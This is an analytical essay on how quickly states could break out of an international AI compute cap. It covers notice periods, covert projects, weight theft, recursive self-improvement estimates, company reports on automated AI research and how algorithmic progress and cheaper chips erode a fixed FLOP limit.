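The methods stage is the hardest to time. Engineers who have trained one frontier model can train another like it without learning anything new, so this stage may take almost no time if the goal is only to overtake a frozen frontier. Going well beyond the frontier requires discoveries, which may come quickly, slowly or never.

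The time needed to turn a model into power depends on the kind of power. A cyberattack could begin the day the model is ready, while new weapons have to be manufactured and tested, which better thinking can speed up only to a limited extent. An unfinished model may already be good enough to start work on either. Assuming a year for this step, as the example did, would be unwise unless the danger clearly requires building something.

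### Four ways to break out

If a state withdraws openly, the other parties know immediately, but the state can use all its compute. If the violator in the example threw out the inspectors and used 5 million H100-equivalents, a third of what Epoch AI counted worldwide in late 2025, it would finish the run of 5 × 10^27 FLOP in 23 days instead of three years. The others would have to respond before then. This supports the view in *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by one of the scenario's writers, that a breakdown of the deal is probably a bigger risk than a secret project, and a more neglected one.

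Under Plan A, if the deal collapses, each side destroys the computing capacity that the other has built since signing, so that both start with less. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes two ways to do this. One is to install switches that let the rival disable the chips. The other is to put American data centers in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada, since destroying them in third countries would be less likely to start a world war. MIRI would have a departing state help disable its chip clusters during its year of notice, and would still allow action against it afterwards if it raced for superintelligence.

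By contrast, a covert state project would be slow because it can use only what it could hide, but it may take a long time to detect. Plan A's forecasters expect such a project to need a decade, which helps the other side only if it uses that time to look for the project.

Stealing a permitted model does not put the thief over the cap, but it very quickly improves the thief's starting point. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) examine chips with a built-in processor that can prove how the chip has been used. They note that getting around limits on AI development would require compromising a large number of chips, while smuggling out a finished model might require compromising only one. In the example, stolen weights would save the violator the four months it needs to catch up with its rival. They might save much less of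 the three years needed to reach a far stronger model, because that could require a new training run, although the stolen model would be a better assistant for planning it. Unless weights are very secure, careful analysts should assume that every party starts from the best permitted model anywhere.

A country that never joined the agreement doesn't violate it by catching up, so its breakout time is best measured from when it first does something the agreement would forbid a member to do. Scher and colleagues think the next developer after the United States and China is probably a couple of years behind. MIRI hopes to widen that gap by denying outsiders new chips, since the ones they have will wear out. It thinks a country short of computing power would need many years to make up the difference with better algorithms. If an outsider did come close to catching up, members would have to stop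 it or be free to resume advancing their own AI, and the withdrawal clause would determine how soon they could resume.

### Notice periods

A notice period is how long a state promises to remain bound after saying that it will leave. The other states have the notice period plus the leaving state's breakout time to prepare, or only the breakout time if it breaks that promise. *How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement* (2020) gives the usual argument for long notice, which is that it discourages sudden, opportunistic exits, while the right to leave makes states more willing to join.

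Finke considers breakout from the perspective of a state that wants to leave the agreement. He assumes that the NATO countries and China have signed a limit on training but cannot reliably foresee or stop a buildup elsewhere. In his scenario, a country outside the agreement that had been far behind acquires enough chips for a training run at the limit and starts building a data center to house them. Finke thinks members should be able to withdraw in time to stay ahead of that country. He takes the limit to be roughly what one American data center contributes to a frontier training run. The fastest planned construction of a gigawatt site takes 12 months, and the fastest completed frontier facility took about 4 months, so he recommends 4 months' notice.

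That is fairly short for an international agreement, at the 28th percentile of the 86 that Koremenos and Nau (2010) analyzed in *Exit, No Exit*. The START treaty on strategic nuclear arms required six months' notice of withdrawal, its successor New START three months, and the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 two years.

Finke's scenario seems to allow longer notice than he recommends. Four months is a record, and shorter than the 150 days Epoch AI allows for fitting out a finished building. A country that had been far behind would probably need a year or more, and would then still have to train its model. Finke warns that construction could get faster, for instance if it becomes easier to build a data center of the smallest size that the agreement restricts. He also says he would leave out the withdrawal clause if no outsider had a realistic chance of building frontier AI.

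The same withdrawal clause has to serve members who fear an outsider and members who fear each other. A short notice period lets a member respond to an outsider, but it also lets a member that wants to win the AI race leave lawfully and keep its chips and engineers. MIRI's twelve-month notice period is safer against a member trying to win, provided that member spends the time dismantling its chip clusters and not preparing to use them.

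## How AI research by AI shortens breakout time near a threshold

The search for better methods is the part of a breakout whose length is hardest to estimate, and AI systems now do a growing share of it. If they come to do nearly all of it, each improved system could speed up the search for the next one. A violator would then progress fastest just before the danger threshold. The last stage of uranium enrichment also goes quickly, but the centrifuges don't get faster along the way, as the AI systems doing the research would.

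### How the feedback loop works

Recursive self-improvement begins when a developer trains a model that can write code, design experiments and interpret the results. The developer runs thousands of copies of this model to research training methods, and the copies find methods that use the same chips more efficiently. The developer uses those methods to train a better model or run more copies, so more capable or more numerous copies do the next round of research.

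The mathematician I. J. Good described such a process in 1965 and thought it would "unquestionably" lead to an "intelligence explosion". Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, point out that it might not, because good ideas may get harder to find faster than AI gets better at finding them, or the work may come to depend on something AI can't supply, such as more chips or data.

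AI could also speed up its own development by designing better chips. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes several such feedback loops, including one in which AI improves AI software. The software loop is the most worrying for an agreement because it needs no new hardware, so a state with a hidden data center could run it without buying anything that inspectors track.

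Each round of the loop takes some time, which *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) calls the generation time. If the generation time has a minimum, capability can't rise to infinity by a fixed date, however large the gain from each round. It can still grow faster than exponentially, and because the danger threshold is finite, a fast breakout is still possible. But the minimum helps inspectors by limiting how fast breakout can be. If a new generation takes at least a month and the threshold is three generations away, breakout takes at least three months. With larger gains per round, reaching the threshold would take fewer rounds, perhaps only one.

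The same paper notes that the loop widens the gap between a leading AI system and a rival a few months behind. A small head start gained by cheating could therefore become more valuable with time.

### The returns to research

Researchers tend to make the easy discoveries first, so each further improvement takes more work. Economists who model the software loop describe this with r, the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research done so far doubles. Efficiency doubles when the same chips can run twice as many equally capable AI researchers, or when the AI researchers' ability improves by an amount as useful as having twice as many copies.

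By this definition, each doubling of software efficiency takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before. But if AI does all the research and the number of chips is fixed, each doubling also provides twice as many researchers. If twice as many researchers get through the work twice as fast, then

time for the next doubling = time for the last doubling × 2^(1/r − 1)

When r is 1, the extra work and the extra researchers cancel out, and every doubling takes equally long. When r is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the last, and when r is below 1, each takes more, even though AI is doing all the research.

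Suppose the first doubling takes six months and the danger threshold is five doublings away:

| r | Months for each of the five doublings | Whole path | Last two doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6, 4.2, 3, 2.1, 1.5 | 17 months | 3.6 months |
| 1.2 | 6, 5.3, 4.8, 4.2, 3.8 | 24 months | 8 months |
| 1 | 6, 6, 6, 6, 6 | 30 months | 12 months |
| 0.7 | 6, 8.1, 10.9, 14.6, 19.7 | 59 months | 34 months |

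Suppose the parties have capped AI two doublings below the threshold, and that detecting a violation and responding to it takes six months in total. If r is 2, a violator with the same chips reaches the threshold in only 3.6 months, before the response. A cap three doublings below the threshold would give the parties barely enough time, at 6.6 months. If r is 0.7, a cap just one doubling below gives them more than a year and a half. So whether a cap close to the threshold is fragile depends on r, at least in this simple version of the model.

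The formula applies only once AI does all the research. If the cap is below that level, a violator would first have to develop AI that can replace its researchers, with people still doing much of the work. Every party would lawfully have such AI already if the cap were higher, which is a strong reason to set it below full automation, as MIRI's draft is meant to do.

### How large r might be

The most detailed public estimate comes from Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* They start with Epoch AI's finding on computer vision, where training efficiency doubled about 1.4 times for each doubling of the researcher population. They then adjust this figure for the ways in which fully automated research on a fixed stock of chips would be different:

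| Reason for the adjustment | r after it |
|---|---|
| Starting figure from computer vision | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also makes models more capable | 2.8 |
| Developers improve models after the main training run | 4 |
| Compute for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers no longer get larger machines to invent methods for | 1.7 |
| Returns worsen as software approaches its limits | 1.2 |

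The starting figure comes from data on a different branch of AI. Several of the adjustments rest on judgment, and each of these is large enough to change the answer, so Davidson and Houlden give a range from 0.4 to 3.6, with a central estimate of 1.2. In the six-month example, the threshold would be 14 months away at a value of 3.6 and 49 years away at 0.4.

They also simulate the total size of the acceleration. They think there is about a 60 percent chance that software improvements alone would compress more than three years of AI progress into one year, and about a 20 percent chance that they would compress more than ten. A year of progress means a year at the recent pace, which came from more chips as well as better software. They call the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and put little faith in its specific numbers.

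Davidson and Houlden assume that doubling the number of researchers less than doubles the pace of research, because researchers working at the same time duplicate one another's efforts and share a fixed supply of chips for experiments. With their median assumptions, twice as many AI researchers speed up research by about 23 percent. This changes the multiplier in the formula to 2^(0.3 × (1/r − 1)), so the last two doublings take 8.4 months at r = 2 and 16.4 months at r = 0.7. This twofold difference is still important, though smaller than the ninefold difference without the adjustment.

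Over a few doublings, the initial speed-up from automation may matter more than r. Davidson and Houlden imagine a company replacing each researcher with 30 equally able AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast. They estimate that the company's software would improve between 2 and 32 times as fast as it recently has, with a median of 8. They take the recent doubling time to be three months, so at the median the first doubling after automation would take about 11 days. Five doublings would take around seven weeks at r = 2 and ten weeks at r = 0.7. On these assumptions, a cap that permits full automation would be fragile even if r were well below 1.

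The estimate of seven to ten weeks is for a project with as many chips as a leading company. A hidden project with fewer chips could run fewer AI researchers and experiments.

### Whether experiments need too much compute

The main objection to a software-only acceleration is that AI research depends on experiments. Someone with an idea for a better training method has to train models to find out whether it works, and a thousand times as many AI researchers would have to share the same chips to do this. Epoch AI estimates that in 2024 OpenAI used only about 10 percent of its research compute for final training runs, and the rest for experiments and other training that did not directly produce a released model.

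How serious this is depends on how well thought can replace experiments. Davidson and Houlden assume that extra thinking always speeds up research, though by less and less. If thought is a poorer substitute than they assume, chips put a ceiling on research speed, however many AI researchers there are. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites an attempt by two of its authors, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, to settle the question using changes in the relative prices of labor and compute, but their findings were inconclusive.

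Supporters of the software loop reply that better researchers would waste less compute, since they could choose experiments more carefully, run them on smaller models and catch bugs before a run begins. AI 2027 draws on the opinions of AI researchers who were asked how they would manage with a tenth of their compute, and who thought their progress would be 40 percent slower. From this and other assumptions, it estimates that full automation would speed up software progress by a factor of 21. This extrapolates a long way from the opinions of people who have never worked in a fully automated laboratory.

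Training time is a related obstacle, since training a frontier model from scratch takes months. In *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) conclude that there may be ways around both obstacles. For example, better methods reduce the compute needed for experiments and training runs, so developers could fit more of them into the same time. Developers can also improve a model after its main training run without repeating that run.

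But recent work gives the objection another form. Algorithmic progress may depend on growing compute because many of the best methods pay off only in large training runs. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme case in which capability is

C = min(A, T) × T

where A is algorithmic efficiency and T is training compute. With T fixed at 100, improving A from 10 to 100 raises capability from 1,000 to 10,000. Improving A any further achieves nothing until the developer gets more compute. They think the evidence that past progress favored large training runs is conclusive, though this does not make the extreme formula true.

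Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, two skeptics whom Davidson and Houlden cite, doubt that a software-only acceleration would last beyond a tenfold improvement in algorithms. Tenfold is about 3.3 doublings, so if they are right, a violator would stall before reaching a threshold five doublings away but could still cross one that is two away. Even on their view, a cap very close to the threshold would be unwise.

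Compute bottlenecks would probably slow a secret project more than a state that withdraws openly and uses all its chips, so they are more reassuring about secret projects than about open withdrawal.

### Whether AI progress already sustains itself

Cunningham and colleagues test whether AI is already improving fast enough to keep accelerating without more people, chips or other outside inputs. They call this self-sustaining acceleration. It does not require full automation, because AI that helps human researchers can also speed up the development of better AI.

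Their test multiplies three quantities:

- how fast algorithmic efficiency grows for a given growth in research effort
- how much research effort grows when AI becomes more capable
- how much more capable AI becomes when algorithmic efficiency rises.

If the product is greater than 1, progress accelerates on its own. They estimate the first quantity at 1, because efficiency and research effort have each roughly tripled every year. The third is about 6.5 when capability is measured on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines the results of many tests into one score. For the product to exceed 1, the second therefore has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means one more point on the index has to make AI research about 15 percent more productive.

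For comparison, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7 and 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. Anthropic's engineers reported in 2026 that Claude made them about four times as productive, which is a compounded gain of about 9 percent per point. A gain of 15 percent per point would have made them roughly ten times as productive. The paper concludes that the feedback is "not currently strong enough" to sustain an acceleration, but seems to be getting stronger.

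This conclusion depends on the figure for algorithmic progress. The paper assumes that efficiency triples every year, but it also lists an estimate of a tenfold improvement, which counts methods used after the main training run. If efficiency instead improves tenfold and nothing else changes, the required gain falls to about 7 percent per point, less than the 9 percent estimated from the survey. However, the engineers' fourfold estimate is probably too high, and research effort may now be growing faster than threefold. Either would make the loop weaker than this calculation suggests.

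In a 2026 note, Tom Cunningham and Whitfill of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, call the estimate "very loose and meant to be a first draft" and say they can't rule out a rapid and extended acceleration. So it would be a mistake to assume the loop is safely below the threshold when setting a cap.

Governments also cannot safely wait until they see progress speed up. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models AI self-improvement much as epidemiologists model a disease, with a reproduction number that determines whether each improvement leads to a larger or smaller one in the next development cycle. This number can rise above 1 before any acceleration is visible. Progress can also be fast while the number is below 1, if people and chips are driving that progress.

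An acceleration that sustains itself may also be confined to a few kinds of work. AI is better at tasks with a quick, reliable test of success, such as making code run faster. Suppose two necessary parts of training each use half the compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if that part no longer needed any compute, training would still need half as much as before. Cunningham and colleagues call this kind of temporary acceleration a growth spurt. They also think AI could improve rapidly at AI research and mathematics but slowly elsewhere. That narrow progress might be enough to cross the danger threshold of an agreement aimed at preventing automated cyberattacks, but it might not be enough under an agreement concerned with weapons that someone has to build and test.

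### Independent measurements of AI's contribution

Epoch AI found that the best score on the ECI, an outside measure of the pace of progress, began to rise 90 percent faster in April 2024, roughly when developers turned to models that reason at length before answering. This acceleration came before the coding agents of 2025, so it probably owed little to AI doing research.

METR has tested AI's contribution more directly, using a public contest to train a small language model, NanoGPT, as fast as possible. Contributors had made training 33 times faster through 82 improvements, and METR estimated that each further 1% speedup took about 16 hours of human work. METR asked six AI models to improve a highly optimized version from March 2026, with budgets of up to $10,000. According to The Decoder, the models made only small contributions.

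One explanation is that people had already found the easy improvements. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent to a robot that picks the lower apples and leaves the higher ones to people. If each new model can find only slightly harder improvements than the last, its release brings a burst of discoveries and then a slowdown. The NanoGPT test is useful because an outsider ran it and set a clear measure of success, but training one small model is a poor proxy for the work of a frontier laboratory.

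An earlier experiment found that AI tools from early 2025 made experienced software developers less productive. AI has improved a great deal since, but the result is still a good reason not to treat heavy use of AI as proof of faster work.

### What the companies report

Anthropic and OpenAI have much better data on their own research, but they choose what to publish. In September 2026 Anthropic introduced an R&D Automation Index, which uses a scale developed by Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI does nothing, to AL5, where it works without human involvement. At AL4, AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Anthropic judged the levels from internal records, including Slack messages. Claude worked at AL4 in 26 percent of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1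 percent in February. More than 90 percent was at AL3 or above, which includes work that people direct closely, and none was at AL5.

Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges there is no standard method for such an index and that using AI to assess AI's work is risky. The index also measures who does the work rather than how fast it gets done. If Claude did that 26 percent instantly and everything else took as long as before, the R&D work as a whole would go only about 35 percent faster. The parts that people still do limit the total speed, a principle known as Amdahl's law. The Decoder reports that human review of code has already become a bottleneck at Anthropic.

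OpenAI's figures mostly show how much AI its researchers use. In July 2026 it said the share of its research compute used to run coding models had grown a hundredfold in six months. A chart from its September report, reproduced by the programmer Simon Willison, shows the median researcher's daily spending on coding agents rising from almost nothing in February to about $600 in late August. Willison (2026) guesses that the steep rise in late July began when employees got access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI presumably finds the agents useful, since it spends this much on them, but the spending does not measure how much sooner the next model will be ready.

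Some of Anthropic's evidence measures what AI can do. In its own comparison of research decisions by Claude and human researchers, Claude Mythos Preview made the better choice 64 percent of the time in April 2026, compared with 50 percent for Anthropic's 2025 models. *When AI builds itself* cites a public test of whether AI can reproduce published research from the original code and data. Success rates rose from about 20 percent in 2024 to near the maximum fifteen months later, though reproducing a result is easier than discovering one.

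Estimates of the overall speed-up depend mostly on what staff believe. In METR's early 2026 survey, technical workers reported that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, well below the fourfold gain at Anthropic. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, an assessment of Anthropic's February risk report, warns that such surveys rarely give well-calibrated answers. It also criticizes Anthropic's argument for overlooking the possibility of AI research accelerating substantially before full automation. This matters for a cap because a rule triggered only by full automation could take effect after breakout time had already shortened.

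Observers also disagree about whether Anthropic's models show an acceleration. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* argues that Mythos Preview was a sudden jump in capability, but says the jump may be temporary if it came from an unusually large training run. Anthropic calculates its own version of the ECI, which combines internal and public tests, according to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*. If Anthropic tunes its models more closely to its internal tests than to the public ones, its scores will be too high compared with Epoch AI's. The writer Ramez Naam has tried to correct for this by converting the Mythos score to the public scale, with help from Claude. Both objections are reasonable, and both are consistent with Mythos Preview being a better model.

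*When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's research center CSET, says that evidence on automated AI research depends almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases" by companies. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) propose that developers track measures besides test scores, such as the share of research spending that goes to capital rather than labor. Nobody outside the companies knows how much they spend on running AI systems as researchers, one of the figures needed to estimate how strongly AI research by AI feeds back on itself.

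Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic has promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access comparable to its employees'. METR worked there from August to October 2026, using internal data, interviews and test scores for unreleased models. Globaia, a website that presents METR's data for teaching, summarizes the result as roughly twice the pace of progress on well-specified tasks. This is the most recent evidence, though AI may be improving more slowly on work that is harder to specify. If research in general went twice as fast, the research stage of a breakout would take half as long, even if the loop never became self-sustaining.

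## How cheaper chips and better algorithms weaken a fixed cap

Even if AI never speeds up its own development much, people will keep finding better ways to train it and building cheaper chips. A fixed cap in FLOP therefore gets weaker every year, even if nobody breaks it.

### Effective compute

Researchers describe this with a quantity called effective compute, which Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines as

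effective compute = physical compute × algorithmic efficiency

A FLOP cap limits only physical compute. If a new method reaches the same capability with a third of the FLOP, a run of 10^24 FLOP that uses it has an effective compute of 3 × 10^24 FLOP, measured by the old method.

If efficiency triples each year, as Scher and colleagues assume, a legal run of 10^24 FLOP would match the frozen frontier of 5 × 10^26 FLOP from the earlier example in under six years. If efficiency rises sixfold a year, it would take about three and a half years.

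A cap on training compute still removes a little over half of the growth in effective compute, measured on a logarithmic scale. The training compute of notable models has been growing about 4.1-fold a year, according to an estimate cited in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025). With efficiency also tripling each year, effective compute grows about twelvefold a year without a cap and threefold with one.

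### When a dangerous model fits under the cap

Suppose a dangerous model would take 10^28 FLOP with today's methods, ten thousand times MIRI's cap of 10^24. If the requirement falls by a factor g every year, it reaches the cap after ln(10,000) / ln(g) years:

| Yearly gain in efficiency | FLOP needed after three years | Years until 10^24 is enough |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 3.7 × 10^26 | 8.4 |
| 6 times | 4.6 × 10^25 | 5.1 |
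| 60 times | 4.6 × 10^22 | 2.2 |

The 10^28 figure is a guess. If the true figure is ten times higher, the cap lasts two more years with a threefold yearly gain and seven more months with a sixtyfold one. The yearly gain matters more than the starting figure, and estimates of that gain differ widely.

### Why the estimates differ

The threefold figure comes from a 2024 paper led by Anson Ho of Epoch AI. It covers language models from 2012 to 2023 and excludes improvements made after the main training run. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, from February 2026, compares it with a guess by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and an estimate based on falling prices. In all three, the compute needed for a given capability halves every six to eight months.

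Newer work mostly gives higher numbers. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined the scores of 179 models on 38 tests into one scale of capability. They then assumed that

capability = k × ln(training FLOP) + b

where k is how much capability rises with compute and b is the quality of the methods. To find k, they used three generations of Meta's Llama models, because Meta trained each generation at several sizes with the same recipe. This gave an average k of 0.168. Among the leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six.

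That result depends heavily on k. The yearly gain is fourfold using only the Llama 2 models and twentyfold using only Llama 3.1. The full range runs from 1, meaning no progress, to 50. Tracking the models with the best methods instead of the most capable models raises the central estimate to 9.

MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates how quickly the training compute needed for a capability falls after a model first reaches it. For each level of capability, the paper fits a line through the models from 2023 to 2025 that reached it with record-low training compute. The compute needed falls 16-fold a year on the median line, and about 60-fold in an average that gives more weight to the lines the author trusts. The author expected a fall of about 20-fold over the following year, with an 80 percent interval from 2-fold to 200-fold.

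Such lines often pass through only a few models. In an extreme case from Epoch AI, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with a fifth of the training compute. Taken literally, that rate would be a 5^12-fold gain per year, or about 240 million-fold. Readers of the MIRI post also objected that developers increasingly tune models to do well on tests. Newer models tend to use more compute while answering, which a count of training FLOP leaves out.

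The sixtyfold rate is probably also too high for the dangerous model in the example because developers who are catching up can use distillation, which means training a small model on the answers of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early distilled model, kept 97 percent of the larger model's capability with 3 percent of the training compute. Distillation is not possible when the larger model does not exist yet, so the catch-up rate is more relevant to a country outside the agreement, or to a state that has kept a forbidden model and wants to reproduce it with less compute.

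The Epoch AI post reviews this literature and estimates about tenfold a year, with an 80 percent interval from twofold to 50-fold. It notes that this guess might change from one day to the next. At tenfold a year, the cap in the example lasts four years.

### Whether progress would slow under a cap

All these estimates come from a period when training runs were growing quickly. Gundlach and colleagues investigated how much of the progress depended on that growth. The 2024 paper implied that language models became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach's team trained small models with and without the best-known innovations of those years and found a combined gain of less than tenfold. Innovations they did not test might contribute up to another factor of ten, for a total below 100.

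Most of the missing gain seems to come from methods that help more in larger runs. The most important is the transformer, the design behind today's language models. The LSTM, the older design that the transformer replaced, needed 7.9 times as much compute to reach a modest level of performance and 29 times as much to reach a better one. In an extrapolation to the large runs of 2023, the transformer and a better balance between model size and training data account for 88 percent of the gains that Gundlach and colleagues could reconstruct, again on a logarithmic scale.

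If this is right, a cap on training also slows efficiency gains, because the benefit from such methods stops increasing when runs stop growing. A hundredfold gain over eleven years is only a factor of about 1.5 per year. At that rate, it would take 22 years before a model that initially needs 10^28 FLOP could be trained under a cap of 10^24.

Counting on 22 years would be imprudent. The largest transformer in these experiments had 29 million weights, and Epoch AI objects that the results are extrapolated over about five orders of magnitude. A legal run of 10^24 FLOP is also large enough to benefit from a new method that works best at scale. Epoch AI thinks much of the recent progress came from better training data, partly because capabilities kept rising in a year when training compute grew little. Developers could keep improving their data under a cap. A negotiator should probably assume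 that a fixed cap four orders of magnitude below the danger threshold will last between two and eight years, far short of the decades that MIRI wants.

### What sixteen chips can do

The largest cluster that MIRI's draft leaves unmonitored is 16 H100s, which would take five years to reach 10^24 FLOP at 40 percent of their theoretical speed. Scher and colleagues estimate two years because they assume higher utilization and lower-precision numbers, which the chip processes twice as fast.

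Better methods quickly shorten the time a small cluster needs to match what 10^24 FLOP achieves today. The table gives this time if efficiency triples every year. The last column also assumes that the treaty counts chips instead of H100-equivalents, and that new chips double in speed every two years.

| Start of the run | Limit of 16 H100-equivalents | Limit of 16 chips of the newest type |
|---|---|---|
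| Now | 5 years | 5 years |
| In 2 years | 6.7 months | 3.3 months |
| In 4 years | 3 weeks | 6 days |

Faster chips don't change the middle column because an H100-equivalent is a unit of speed. MIRI's draft sensibly states its limit in this unit, so only better algorithms can weaken the limit for anyone who complies with it.

If efficiency triples every year, a cheat could finish the five-year run soonest by waiting about a year and a half and then training for eleven months, which takes two and a half years in total. Training the dangerous model on sixteen H100s would take 50,000 years with today's methods. But a group that waited for the right moment to start could finish about eleven years from now if efficiency grows threefold a year, seven if it grows sixfold, and a little over three if it grows sixtyfold. This assumes that such a capable model would fit in the memory of sixteen chips.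 On these numbers, unmonitored clusters become dangerous between one and two and a half years after monitored runs under the cap do.

### Cheaper chips and more of them

Cheaper chips matter mainly to people who ignore the limit on clusters. Training the dangerous model in one year would take about 800,000 H100s at 40 percent of their theoretical speed, or $25 billion worth at 2025 prices. Suppose that algorithmic efficiency triples every year and, purely as an illustration, that the price of a given amount of computing halves every two years.

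| Years from now | Cost of the chips with better methods alone | With cheaper chips too |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $25 billion | $25 billion |
| 5 | $100 million | $18 million |
| 10 | $420,000 | $13,000 |

Only a few states and companies can spend $25 billion on chips, while many organizations can spend $18 million. Most of the drop from $25 billion to $18 million comes from better algorithms, but cheaper chips make the cost affordable for small groups several years sooner. More efficient chips also use less electricity for the same work, which makes a secret data center harder to find.

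Growth in the number of chips also adds to the danger because more of them can go undetected. Scher and colleagues argue that the risk depends on how many chips are unmonitored, however small their share, so hidden old chips still matter when new, monitored ones vastly outnumber them. If 1.5 percent of 15 million H100-equivalents escapes the search, as Plan A's forecasters estimate, the cheat has 225,000. At half their theoretical speed, these would finish the run of 5 × 10^27 FLOP from the earlier example in 17 months. If the world's stock grows tenfold before the agreement begins and the same share escapes, the run takes seven weeks. Inspectors under an early agreement therefore have fewer chips to find and can miss a larger share at the same risk.

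### Lowering the cap every year

To hold capability constant, the cap would have to fall as fast as efficiency rises. If methods improve threefold a year, the cap on training would have to fall from 10^24 FLOP to 10^22 in a little over four years. Within two and a half years, the limit on unmonitored clusters would have to fall from 16 H100-equivalents to one. After that, inspectors would have to monitor ordinary computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that this is feasible and think it would be wrong even if it were.

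Enforcement gets harder well before then. Scher and colleagues think that data centers with 100,000 chips are easy to find and that those with 10,000 probably are too. They are unsure whether those with 1,000 are, and expect that sites with fewer than 100 may be quite hard to find.

A schedule also requires knowing how fast methods are improving, which is hard to measure. Ho and colleagues used simulated data to test whether their capability scale would detect a sudden doubling in the pace of progress. Under realistic conditions it detected the doubling within two or three months, but it also raised a false alarm in 38 percent of the simulations where the pace had not changed. A halt would presumably weaken the signal, because there would be fewer new models to test. MIRI's draft would let inspectors gather some evidence of their own by examining the models trained between 10^22 and 10^24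 FLOP.

Progress can also come in jumps. According to the 2024 paper, the transformer cut the compute needed for training by a factor of 7.2, about two years of ordinary progress at once. Under MIRI's draft, the director could use an emergency power to lower the cap, but keeping it lower for more than thirty days would require the consent of both the United States and China. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, instead has a council of fifteen states that decides by majority if it can't reach consensus within 24 hours. That makes it easier to lower the cap in time, but a great power may refuse to join an agreement that lets other states outvote it on the cap.

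### Restricting research

If lowering the cap can't keep up with better methods, governments could instead slow the research that produces them. MIRI's draft divides restricted research into work that governments must monitor and work they must ban. The restrictions cover more efficient training, ways of spreading training over many sites, and better AI chips. Any training run above 10^22 FLOP may use only methods on an approved list, and inspectors read the code to check. An unfamiliar method in the code would be evidence that somebody had done forbidden research.

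It is hard to decide how broad the ban should be. The treaty text published with the book restricts any improvement in the capability or efficiency of frontier models, as well as all research on kinds of AI other than machine learning. MIRI's narrower draft agreement restricts methods that would make general AI significantly more capable or dramatically cheaper to train, but not specific applications such as medical diagnosis. Researchers would accept the narrower ban more readily, but the small improvements it permits would compound. Ten improvements of 25 percent each would make training more than nine times as efficient.

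The number of people to watch depends on the kind of research. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to frontier models. About 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and millions have basic technical knowledge. A large secret program would probably attract attention, but a handful of people working on an unusual approach with ordinary computers might not. As AI does more of the research, watching people will reveal less about it.

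American law offers an uncertain precedent. Since 1946 the United States has treated much information about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment anyone produces it, even a private citizen. In 1979 the government went to court to stop a magazine from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb, then dropped the case, so the Supreme Court never decided whether the rule violates freedom of speech. A ban on AI research would affect many more people and would probably face the same challenge.

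### Stopping chip production

MIRI's draft allows factories to keep making AI chips as long as inspectors can track each chip to a monitored site, and it lets the Executive Council limit yearly production. Stopping production entirely would be simpler to verify and would leave no new chips to smuggle. It would also shrink the stock of AI chips, since they usually last only a few years in service.

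Scher and colleagues object that stopping chip production would give up the benefits of running existing AI on new chips. It would also still require inspectors to check that the factories were shut or making something else. A stop also doesn't address improvements in algorithms. If efficiency triples every year, 100,000 hidden chips do the work of 900,000 after two years, unless many have failed by then. Stopping production is therefore a poor substitute for limits on research and works best alongside them.

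### Restraining algorithms or restraining compute

Plan A lets compute grow enormously in monitored sites and tries to hold back algorithms. One contributor to the scenario suggests an alternative, "Plan A*", that does the reverse. Governments would heavily restrict the supply of chips and let algorithms advance, expecting the shortage of compute to slow their progress. The contributor thinks this alone could often gain 15 to 30 years.

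Plan A would be safer against secret violations, because a hidden project can copy published methods but not chips. If the official projects increase their effective compute a hundredfold with published methods, the hidden project gains as much as they do, whereas it gains nothing if they do it with more chips.

Plan A* has the advantage if the agreement collapses, because under Plan A each government would then have a hundred times as many chips within reach. Any method that researchers had held back or overlooked would also become far more powerful once someone used it. Plan A calls for the two sides to destroy each other's new data centers if this happens, but they might fail to do so in the middle of a crisis.

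The findings of Gundlach and colleagues favor Plan A*. If most gains in efficiency need growing compute, then limiting compute also slows algorithmic progress, without anyone having to restrict ideas. Plan A would add the compute that makes new methods effective while trying to restrict those methods. But if better data or small-scale insights drive most of the progress, Plan A* would leave the main source of danger uncontrolled. The choice also depends on whether a secret project or an open collapse of the agreement is the bigger risk. As long as collapse seems more likely, there is a good argument for building fewer chips.

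### If someone finds a far more efficient method

The most serious worry about any cap on compute is that someone will discover a method so efficient that compute hardly matters. Scher and colleagues point out that people learn from far less data than current AI needs, which suggests that much better methods exist. They add that other approaches to AI might need much less compute than today's, and that such a discovery could come with little warning.

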